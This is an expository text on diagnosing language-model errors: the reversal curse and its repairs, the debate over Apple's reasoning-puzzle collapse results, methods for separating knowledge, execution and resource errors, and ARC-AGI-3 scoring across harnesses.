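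Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem in terms of probability. The chance of meeting a name A together with a description B can be split in two ways:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

A model that had perfectly learned to give the description from the name would contain enough information to work out the name from the description. One could ask it about every name it knows and pick the name that makes the description most probable. This takes one question per name, so 30 questions for 30 invented people and a million for a million people. A model that has to answer immediately cannot do this, so it needs a separate link from the description back to the name.

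### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues also put the statement in the prompt with the question. All four sizes of GPT-3 then reversed at least 96.7% of the facts. This suggests that the models can draw the inference, but the test was easy because each statement contained only one name, which a model could copy as its answer.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder version. The researchers put the sentences about all the invented celebrities in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the model had to find the right person among many. It scored nearly 100% on the reversed questions. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, the same model scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, since the test compared each right name with three wrong ones. The fine-tuned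 model always ranked names that had come after a description during training above the others, regardless of the question.

The model received the same sentences in both conditions. It could reverse the facts when the sentences were in its prompt, so the failure comes from how fine-tuning stores facts, not from an inability to reason about them. However, the comparison does not hold resources fixed, because reading the full set for every question takes more computation.

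Several results limit how far this generalises. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a much older model, tends to reverse father and son wrongly even when the prompt states the relationship. Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts compared nonsense objects ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). When the facts belonged to a larger system of categories and properties, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other sentences supported the same conclusion. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which used artificial languages, found that fine-tuning worked better on strings like those in training and that the two methods did equally well on unfamiliar strings.

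Lampinen and colleagues used the model's success with prompts to improve fine-tuning. They gave a model the training sentences in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose to about the level achieved with the prompt, although the researchers had supplied no new facts about the celebrities.

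### Repairing the data and repairing the design

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, changed the training text but not the model or the next-word objective. They added a backwards copy of every training sentence but kept names intact, so that "Daphne Barrington directed the film" would become "film the directed Daphne Barrington". When a seven-billion-parameter model had to produce the names of invented celebrities, this raised its accuracy from 0% to 89.7%. A version that reversed the order of random chunks of text reached 99.0%. Reversing the text word by word or token by token raised accuracy by only two or three points, because it also scrambled the names. Kitouni and colleagues also found that reversing tokens does not solve the problem.

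Other researchers kept the text and changed the training objective. A masked language model learns to fill in hidden words in a sentence using the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small models from scratch on about 40,000 statements about 1,000 made-up entities. The training text gave nearly every fact in both directions, but gave 200 test facts in the forward direction only. Models trained to predict the next word reversed almost none of the 200, while models trained on masked words reversed all of them. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) likewise reports that changing the objective raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama on one task from zero to about 70%.

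So builders can remove the error by changing either the data or the design. To find out why the new objective works, Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a version that never hid the entity that came first in the forward statement. Accuracy on the reversed questions fell to 0% in all three sets of facts where they could run this check. The model has to be trained to predict A from B, either on backwards copies of the text or with an objective that hides A in the original sentence.

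Neither remedy necessarily teaches the model that the two statements express one fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's internal activity for a fact and for its reverse, and found that the two patterns were far apart, as if the model had stored the statements separately. Their tests could have missed a more complicated connection between them.

### Sentences that carry no information

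Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a third kind of repair. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the forward facts. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet a model with one billion parameters went from getting almost no reversals correct to getting 50% correct.

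They also proved that such sentences can work in a one-layer transformer, under simplifying assumptions about how it represents relations. The table illustrates this with one couple, leaving out the words for "husband" and "wife". It shows how strongly each name in a question favours each name as the answer.

| Name in the question | Answer "Alice" | Answer "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | s | 1 |
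| Bob | x | s |

The 1 is the link that the model learns from "Alice's husband is Bob", x is the reverse link, and s is the link from each name to itself. Of all the tables that fit the training sentences, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a table's size and complexity. Here the norm is

√(1 + x² + 2s² + 2|s² − x|)

With the forward fact alone, the norm is smallest, at 1, when s and x are both 0, so the model learns no reverse link. The added sentences require s to be 1. The norm is then 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so the simplest table that fits now includes the reverse link.

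### How much extra data each design needs

If each repair works on its own, the test alone doesn't identify the cause, as in the top row of Fu's table. An evaluator may still be able to identify it from the number of extra examples, as happened with the mushroom program whose rival learned a species from far fewer.

Golovneva and colleagues paired made-up code names at random and trained a model on every pair in the forward direction and on half of them in reverse. With standard training, the model got 0% of the remaining reversals right, so the examples had not taught it a general rule. A model trained this way needs a reversed sentence for each new fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues' masked model needed no reversed sentences for its 200 test facts once it had seen other facts in both directions.

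By this measure the reversal curse is a design flaw and not a reasonable mistake, even though more data would also correct it. Backwards copies support the same conclusion, because a program makes them from text the builders already have and so adds no observations. Choosing the training text is arguably a design decision anyway.

A good design should not reverse every statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B does not always give a valid statement. For example, "Paris is a city" does not mean that a city is Paris. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description fits only one person.

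Whether one-way learning is a reasonable mistake or a design flaw also depends on resources, since adding backwards copies doubles the amount of text to process. Golovneva and colleagues measured the effect of this extra processing in models with 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained on general text and tested with questions about real celebrities.

| Training | Different text (tokens) | Text processed (tokens) | Child named from parent | Average on nine standard tests |
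|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.8% | 47.5 |
| Standard | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.9% | 49.4 |
| With backwards copies, some names intact | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 3.6% | 47.6 |
| With random chunks reversed | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.6% | 48.8 |

If text is scarce, the backwards copies are the better choice, because the models that used them did at least as well as the first row in both of the last two columns. If computing time is scarce, the second row is the right comparison. Keeping some names intact then gains 2.7 points on the celebrity questions and loses 1.8 on the standard tests, so the better design depends on how often users ask questions in reverse. The celebrity scores are so low that we can infer little from them about larger models.

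Diffusion language models involve a similar trade-off. They start from fully masked text and fill it in over several steps, in no fixed order. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), next-word models do better when computing time is limited, but diffusion models overtake them when training text is limited and there is enough computing time to train on it repeatedly.

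*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested one such model, LLaDA, on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. LLaDA supplied the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4% of the time, while GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA's two scores were closer together, and it was better at supplying the previous line. But it was much worse at supplying the next line and had trained on less data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

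Models designed to work in both directions still make some of these errors. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained one such model, LLaDA, on facts about parents and children stated in only one direction. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 47% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 25%. Some of this drop comes from wording rather than direction. The model was right only 24% of the time on "Whose child is A?", which also asks for the parent.

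### The gap in recent models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the effect in 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears and tested whether it could supply the answer. They then asked about the stored facts in both directions. Without time to reason, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the questions that followed the order of the article and 74% of those that reversed it. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse.

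This gap of 9 points is far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-4, but the questions were different. The researchers also could not control the models' training text, which may state many of the facts in both orders. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that newer models learn facts differently.

When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap shrank to 2 points. Much of what remains of the reversal curse in that model is also a resource error, because a longer output corrects it. But it is still not a reasonable mistake, because a design that stored both directions would not need the longer output.

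The gap also disappeared in multiple-choice questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model could succeed without any link from B back to A. A multiple-choice question contains the right name, so the model can start from each option and follow the forward link to see which one fits the description. Reasoning at length may work similarly, with the model proposing candidates and checking them.

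An experiment with invented facts could separate these explanations. A researcher could fine-tune a model on sentences that give the name before the description, confirm that the description does not raise the probability of the right name, and then list four names in the question. If the model now chose correctly, it would have done so without a usable link from description to name. Success on Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice questions would then be no evidence that their models had such a link.

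## Long puzzles that language models fail to finish

Writing out its reasoning lets a language model recover facts that it cannot give immediately, but a longer answer also gives it more chances to make mistakes. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, fail completely at puzzles above a certain size. They suggested that these models may be running into "fundamental barriers". Critics did not dispute that the models had scored zero, but replied that the models had too little room to write their answers and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

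### Four puzzles that can grow

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disk, the player has to move the other n − 1 disks out of the way, and afterward must move them all back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2^n − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

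| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
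| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, and both DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens and analysed about 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and any legal solution counted as correct, whatever its length.

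On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size at which their scores fell to zero, although they had most of their token budget left.

For the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the researchers also put the solution procedure in the prompt, but the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. Following a procedure should take less work than discovering it, so they interpreted this result as a weakness in carrying out logical steps.

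### Answers too long to write, and puzzles with no solution

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits largely to the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, the full answer for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but 13 disks take about 82,000 and 15 take about 328,000. No model could write the longer answers within the limit, so a zero on them is at best a resource error, and counting it as a failure of reasoning is a test fault.

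Lawsen acknowledges that this does not explain the collapse, because most of the models failed before nine disks, where the answer needs only about 5,000 tokens. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites a transcript in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that the first wrong move comes early. With eight disks, it came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that stopped only to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list.

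A larger token budget would not have helped a model that left most of its budget unused, so these failures were not simply due to a lack of resources. If a model stopped when further work would still have improved its answer, the fault was in its rule for when to stop, as it was for the person who stopped adjusting an estimate after two easy steps.

The fault in River Crossing is clearer. At most three pairs can cross with a boat for two people, and at most five with a boat for three. The Apple team used a boat for three with four or more pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. A model that correctly answered that no solution existed would have scored zero. The team later removed these puzzles and pointed out that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

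Lawsen found a smaller mismatch in Blocks World. The instructions asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. A nearly shortest solution is easy to find, but no known method quickly finds the shortest one in every case. A model that followed its instructions may have spent much of its effort looking for the shortest solution when any valid one would have been accepted.

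He also asked four models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a reliable figure. The result suggests that the models knew the procedure, but it does not show that they could carry it out. They may also have written the program from memory, since programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks. A program is enough for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, but Shojaee and colleagues excluded such tools because they wanted to know whether a model can follow the steps itself.

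### How a small error rate becomes a collapse

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves, and never corrects an error, it completes a puzzle of M moves with probability p^M.

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |
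| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Each added disk roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move solves most eight-disk puzzles but almost no twelve-disk ones, so a chart of its scores would show a sharp drop even though its accuracy per move stays the same.

DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time but collapsed at nine disks. If its errors were independent, an 18.2% success rate over 255 moves implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move, which predicts a success rate of about 3% at nine disks. A model with that success rate would fail all of 25 attempts more than 40% of the time, so a small, constant error rate per move is enough to explain the collapse. It would also explain why including the procedure in the prompt did not help, since a model that already knows the procedure but makes mistakes while following it gains little from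 reading it again.

Other results do not fit a constant error rate. If the rate were constant, the first wrong move should come no earlier, on average, in a larger puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It also solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time, but in River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. If that explains the early mistakes, part of the failure is a knowledge error.

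Lawsen objects that the formula ignores a model's ability to notice and adapt to its own limits. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time. If it caught and fixed nine out of ten errors before going on, its effective accuracy would be 99.99%, and it would finish 90% of the time. So if two models make errors equally often, the one that checks its work could look like a far better reasoner on long puzzles.

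Some critics blamed the failures on the randomness with which models usually choose each token. The Apple team tested this by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes it always take the most probable token. The model still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so with one disk fewer than before. Its most probable tokens still led to wrong answers, so random sampling was not the main cause.

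### What remained after the repairs

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with the faults removed. They ran ten trials at each size with one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. No single answer came near the output limit, yet the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

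They conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle and not in the length of the answer. The experiment doesn't establish the first half of this conclusion. Splitting the task removes the limit on output, but one wrong move still ruins the whole trial. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time, however many requests the moves are spread over. The experiment rules out the output limit as the sole cause, but compounding errors could still explain the failures.

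In another version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the moves. They began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but shuffled the disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Counting illegal moves would not reveal this failure.

The results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings but hardly any thought, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, again and again, with every actor beside the right agent throughout. The method fails with a boat for three, which can't hold two pairs, and the puzzles with four and five pairs and such a boat were the hardest for the model. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

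The model also had little trouble with two-person boats. Apple's researchers had used a two-person boat for three pairs, where most of their models failed, and had kept this result as evidence after dropping the impossible puzzles. Gemini's success makes it doubtful that the failure reflects a barrier for reasoning models in general, but it does not show what the earlier models lacked, since Gemini differs from them in both design and training text.

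### Testing execution alone

An evaluator can rule out missing knowledge and poor planning as causes of failure by supplying both the knowledge and the plan, so that the model only has to execute the plan. Shojaee and colleagues came close to this when they put the procedure in the prompt. But the model still had to track every disk's position over hundreds of moves, so the result doesn't show whether the model misapplied the procedure or applied it correctly to the wrong position.

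A stricter test would give the model the procedure and the true current position, and ask for one move. The evaluator would repeat this for positions from all stages of the puzzle, then have the model solve whole puzzles in one go and compare the results with the formula's predictions. If single moves are right 99.9% of the time, the model should finish the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time. A result of 18% would mean that working through a long sequence of moves causes extra errors, such as losing track of the disks or building on an earlier mistake. The single-move test needs many trials, because at 99.9% accuracy a thousand moves produce only about one error.

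If the two figures match, the evaluator has found a steady error rate but not yet its cause. More time per move might lower the rate, or the model might need a different design.

### Starting again from a failed attempt

Another method is to cut off a failed attempt partway and let the model continue from there several times. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* with eight fairly small reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They called the obstacle an execution bottleneck if at least one of eight continuations reached the right answer, and a knowledge bottleneck if none did.

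They then tried three additions to the text at the point where they had cut it: a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check"; a relevant hint, written by a larger model that had solved the problem and been told not to reveal the answer; and a hint meant for some other problem. At the knowledge bottlenecks, relevant hints raised the success rate much more than prompts to reconsider did, and unrelated hints did little. Larger models also made better use of the hints.

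The verdict depends heavily on the number of continuations, N. If each continuation succeeds with probability v, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − v)^N.

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | No success in 8 | No success in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | Almost never |

If eight continuations in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Lee and colleagues checked this on 160 points in failed attempts by one model, Qwen3-4B. At 76 of those points, the first eight continuations all failed. When they ran 64 continuations instead, at least one succeeded at 28 of the 76, so more than a third of the "knowledge" verdicts changed even though the model and the problems were the same.

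The researchers reply that they are asking what a model can reach in practice, not what it could ever reach. They found that even at the 28 points that changed category, hints helped far more than prompts to reconsider. Practical reach is a sensible standard for deciding what help to give a model. But when looking for the cause of an error, the number of attempts matters, because if 64 attempts succeed where eight do not, as sometimes happens, the error is partly a resource error. The extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right answer among them.

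A knowledge bottleneck in this sense is also broader than a knowledge error. For mathematical problems, the hint usually described the key step or the direction of the proof, so a model that succeeds with it may have had all the relevant knowledge but not found the strategy. Lee and colleagues also kept only problems that the model had solved in a quarter to three-quarters of 16 full attempts. If a model can often solve a problem from the start but never from a certain point, it may just have gone wrong earlier, and starting over might work as well as a hint.

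The distinction seems useful in practice. The researchers trained a small model to reason first and to send a short query to a larger model when it was stuck. At the points where the small model chose to send a query, doing so raised the success rate by 5.3 percentage points, while further reasoning instead gained essentially nothing.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Having a model attempt each problem several times from scratch shows whether it fails at the same ones every time. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models 101 engineering tasks, such as designing a controller or a circuit, and ran the resulting designs in simulators. Every task had a reference design that met the requirements, so all were solvable. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time over three trials per task.

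Two models with a pass rate of one third can differ in consistency. One might pass the same third of the tasks in every trial, while the other might have a one-in-three chance of passing each task in any trial. Guo and colleagues distinguish them by dividing the number of tasks passed in all three trials by the number passed at least once. The first model scores 1. The second passes 1/27 of the tasks in all three trials and 19/27 at least once, so it scores 1/19, or about 0.05.

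The second model can evidently produce a correct design for any of the tasks, so more attempts and a way to check them would correct most of its errors. More attempts would not help the first model, which needs new knowledge or a different design. However, three trials are too few to establish that a model consistently fails a task, since a model with a 50% chance of passing will fail all three one time in eight.

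*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models running inside different kinds of surrounding software. One model, Kimi-K2.6, attempted each problem in a 30-problem mathematics competition four times. With its usual tools, it got 104 of 120 attempts right and solved every problem at least once, so all 16 errors were inconsistent. Without the tools, it got 116 right, and all four errors were on the same problem. The model was more accurate without tools, but trying again could have corrected every error it made with them, while four attempts were not enough to solve the problem it missed without them.

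The consistency of a model's errors does not alone identify their cause. A model that lacks a fact may guess a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, so its errors vary even though their cause stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 could sometimes solve the eight-disk puzzle with random sampling but failed it at temperature zero, where its errors repeated only because that setting removed the variation.

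### Labelling the transcripts

An evaluator can also read the model's output to find where it went wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The first error is at move 23, which places disk 5 on a peg that holds the smaller disk 3. More invalid moves follow, and at move 63 the output claims that all the disks have arrived. The puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven disks and at least 63 with six.

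The transcript shows that the model lost track of the disks well before its false announcement, but not why. Labels are therefore most useful for choosing what to vary next in a counterfactual test.

In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,960 failures from 36 model configurations. Their test uses Petri nets, diagrams in which counters move between places according to fixed rules. A typical task is to find how many arrangements of counters can arise within a certain number of steps. Every answer is a single number or a yes or no, so the output limit hardly affects how a model states it, and the researchers verified every item independently. This design avoids both faults that Lawsen found in the Apple study.

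GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, read each failed attempt and described where the reasoning first went wrong. The researchers merged these descriptions into five categories, and a fresh copy of the model then sorted all the failures into them.

| Category | What went wrong first |
|---|---|
| Transition semantics | The model misread the diagram or moved the counters incorrectly |
| Behaviour search | It followed the rules but overlooked a relevant course of events |
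| Property inference | It drew a general conclusion that the facts did not support |
| Solution aggregation | It miscounted, or counted the same arrangement twice |
| Answer emission | It reasoned correctly but reported the wrong answer |

When models reasoned for longer, errors in searching, inferring and counting became less common, but errors in moving the counters stayed about as common. This suggests that extra time helps the higher-level parts of the task more than basic bookkeeping, so the bookkeeping errors are better candidates for a design flaw, though practice on more diagrams might reduce them too.

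The sampling makes this less certain. Koussios and colleagues took at most three failures for each combination of model setting, difficulty, task and answer type, so if a model's bookkeeping errors in one combination fell from 100 to 20, the sample could still contain three of them both times. The labels also come mainly from a language model, which labelled some of its own failures, and people could not check them all. The researchers are reassured that no failure on the two step-counting tasks was labelled "property inference", which makes little sense there. But the labelling model was given the task along with the failure, so this is weaker support than it seems.

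Zhou and colleagues did compare a model's labels with human judgments. The model labelled 2,857 wrong attempts with error codes that could overlap. On 42 transcripts and 17 codes, it agreed with two human annotators 88.0% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. High agreement can make a labeller seem better than it is when most codes are rare. If a code applies to one transcript in ten, two people who assign it at random at that rate will agree 82% of the time.

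Their results also show that labeling an attempt as repetitive can wrongly suggest that it ran out of budget. On one set of very hard questions, about 37% of the wrong attempts in one software setup and 39% in another contained repetitive loops, but just 13% in the first setup and none in the second were labeled as having used up their budget. A larger budget would therefore not have helped most of the looping models.

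### How recent models do

The Apple team tested models from early 2025, and newer ones keep track of changing positions far better. Koussios and colleagues tested models released up to the summer of 2026. Guessing would score about 25% on their questions.

| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 92.9% | 81.4% | 59.8% |
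| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 95.3% | 80.9% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 96.8% | 74.5% | 41.3% |

Accuracy on these Petri net puzzles still falls as the puzzles grow, even when the answer is a single number, but the best model's accuracy does not collapse. The scores do not show how many Tower of Hanoi disks a current model can manage, because that is a different puzzle.

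The three rows for GPT-5.6 Sol come close to a counterfactual test of resources, because only the model's reasoning effort changes. On the hard questions, it gained 46.5 points between medium and extra high effort. Someone who had tested it only at medium effort would have found it barely better than chance and might have reported another barrier. Most of its errors at that setting were resource errors. The 22% it still got wrong at the highest setting could have any of the causes discussed here.

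Writing more text is not enough by itself for a model to solve these puzzles. On a quarter of the test, the researchers switched off the model's internal reasoning and asked it to write its steps in the answer instead. Its accuracy fell from 54.3% to 25.7%, about the level of guessing, even though the written steps were sometimes as long as its usual reasoning. In these answers the model often stated intermediate results without working them out.

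Deciding which of these resource errors are reasonable mistakes is harder, because it requires comparing the model with another design given equal resources. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5 scored 58.1% on the hard questions and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3%, but companies define "medium" differently, so the two models may have used very different numbers of tokens. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of tokens and count the errors that only one of them makes.

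## New games that test learning instead of stored knowledge

Giving two models the same number of tokens makes their resources comparable, but one may still have been trained on more text about the subject of the test. Evaluators rarely know what a model was trained on and cannot erase what it learned, but they can set a task that no model has seen. For example, an evaluator could invent a hundred species of mushroom, make up rules for which are poisonous, and show every model the same fifty specimens. Even a model that had memorised every field guide would have to learn the rules.

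### Skill and what it took to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, shares Wang's view that skill at a task says little about intelligence, since built-in knowledge or long training can produce it. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. His formula uses three quantities, each measured against the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

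- Priors are the part of that program that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the program that even the best solution to the training examples does not supply.

For one task and one course of training,

learning efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

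Chollet averages this over the possible courses of training, weighted by their likelihood, and then over tasks, weighted by the value of skill at each.

Suppose two programs become equally good at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The second had priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 0.7, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.5 + 0.7), or 0.5. They would score the same on an ordinary test, but the first program learned three times as efficiently.

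Nobody can calculate these figures for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet's formula also leaves out computation and time, so a program that takes a year on each example would get the same score as one that takes a second. Wang's definition of intelligence, by contrast, includes limits on both. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

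### Equal scores and unequal rates of learning

In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) similarly distinguishes a system's problem-solving skill at time t, S(t), from the rate at which that skill is improving, S′(t). He thinks intelligence is closer to the second.

Suppose two programs each classify 60 of 100 test mushrooms correctly. The evaluator gives both the same 200 labelled specimens to learn from, then tests them on 100 new mushrooms. The first program now gets 61 right and the second gets 80, so the first gained half a point per hundred specimens and the second gained ten. The first may have studied thousands of mushrooms to reach 60 and have little left to gain, while the second may have seen only fifty.

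Wang points out that a system's current score does not show how fast it learns unless its starting score is also known. He therefore recommends dynamic testing, which measures how much a score rises over a period. Dynamic testing needs larger tests than a single ranking does. With 100 mushrooms, chance alone typically moves a score of 60 by about five points, so an evaluator could easily miss a real difference in learning. The two programs should also start from similar scores, since going from 60 to 70 may be much easier than going from 90 to 100.

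Chollet published his theory with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Wang agrees with much of Chollet's definition but objects that the puzzles are "completely focused on vision". A robot with quite different senses could learn very efficiently and still fail them, so its low mark for learning would be a fault in the test. Wang proposes using tasks that make the same demands on learning but come from different domains.

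### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a new kind of test in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of short games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions do not help.

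The player gets no rules or description of the goal. A language model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply. It has to find out what the keys do, which shapes are objects, and what counts as winning. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned earlier.

The designers tried to limit the knowledge a player needs to what they call core knowledge, such as simple geometry, basic physics, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models.

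ARC-AGI-3 scores players by how few actions they take. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. To score an agent on a level, the Foundation divides the baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 12 scores 69%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The Foundation stops an agent that reaches five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, so an agent that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40%.

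This score comes closer to measuring S′(t) than most tests because it includes the actions a player takes to find out how the game works. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation hoped it would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. But like Chollet's formula, the score leaves out thinking. A model can write thousands of words before pressing a key, and all of that still counts as one action.

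When the Foundation says that humans solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The Foundation dropped games that failed this standard. The 100% figure does not mean that a typical person scores 100%, and OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Nine months of scores

The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the private games used for commercial models. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached an official score of 30.16%. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, cite that score alongside their own result. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

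The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model each frame of the game, sends the model's actions back to the game, and controls what the model can still see of earlier turns. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and replaces long histories with a condensed version, a process called compaction.

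Newer results show the same pattern. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores that the Foundation announced on 4 December.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
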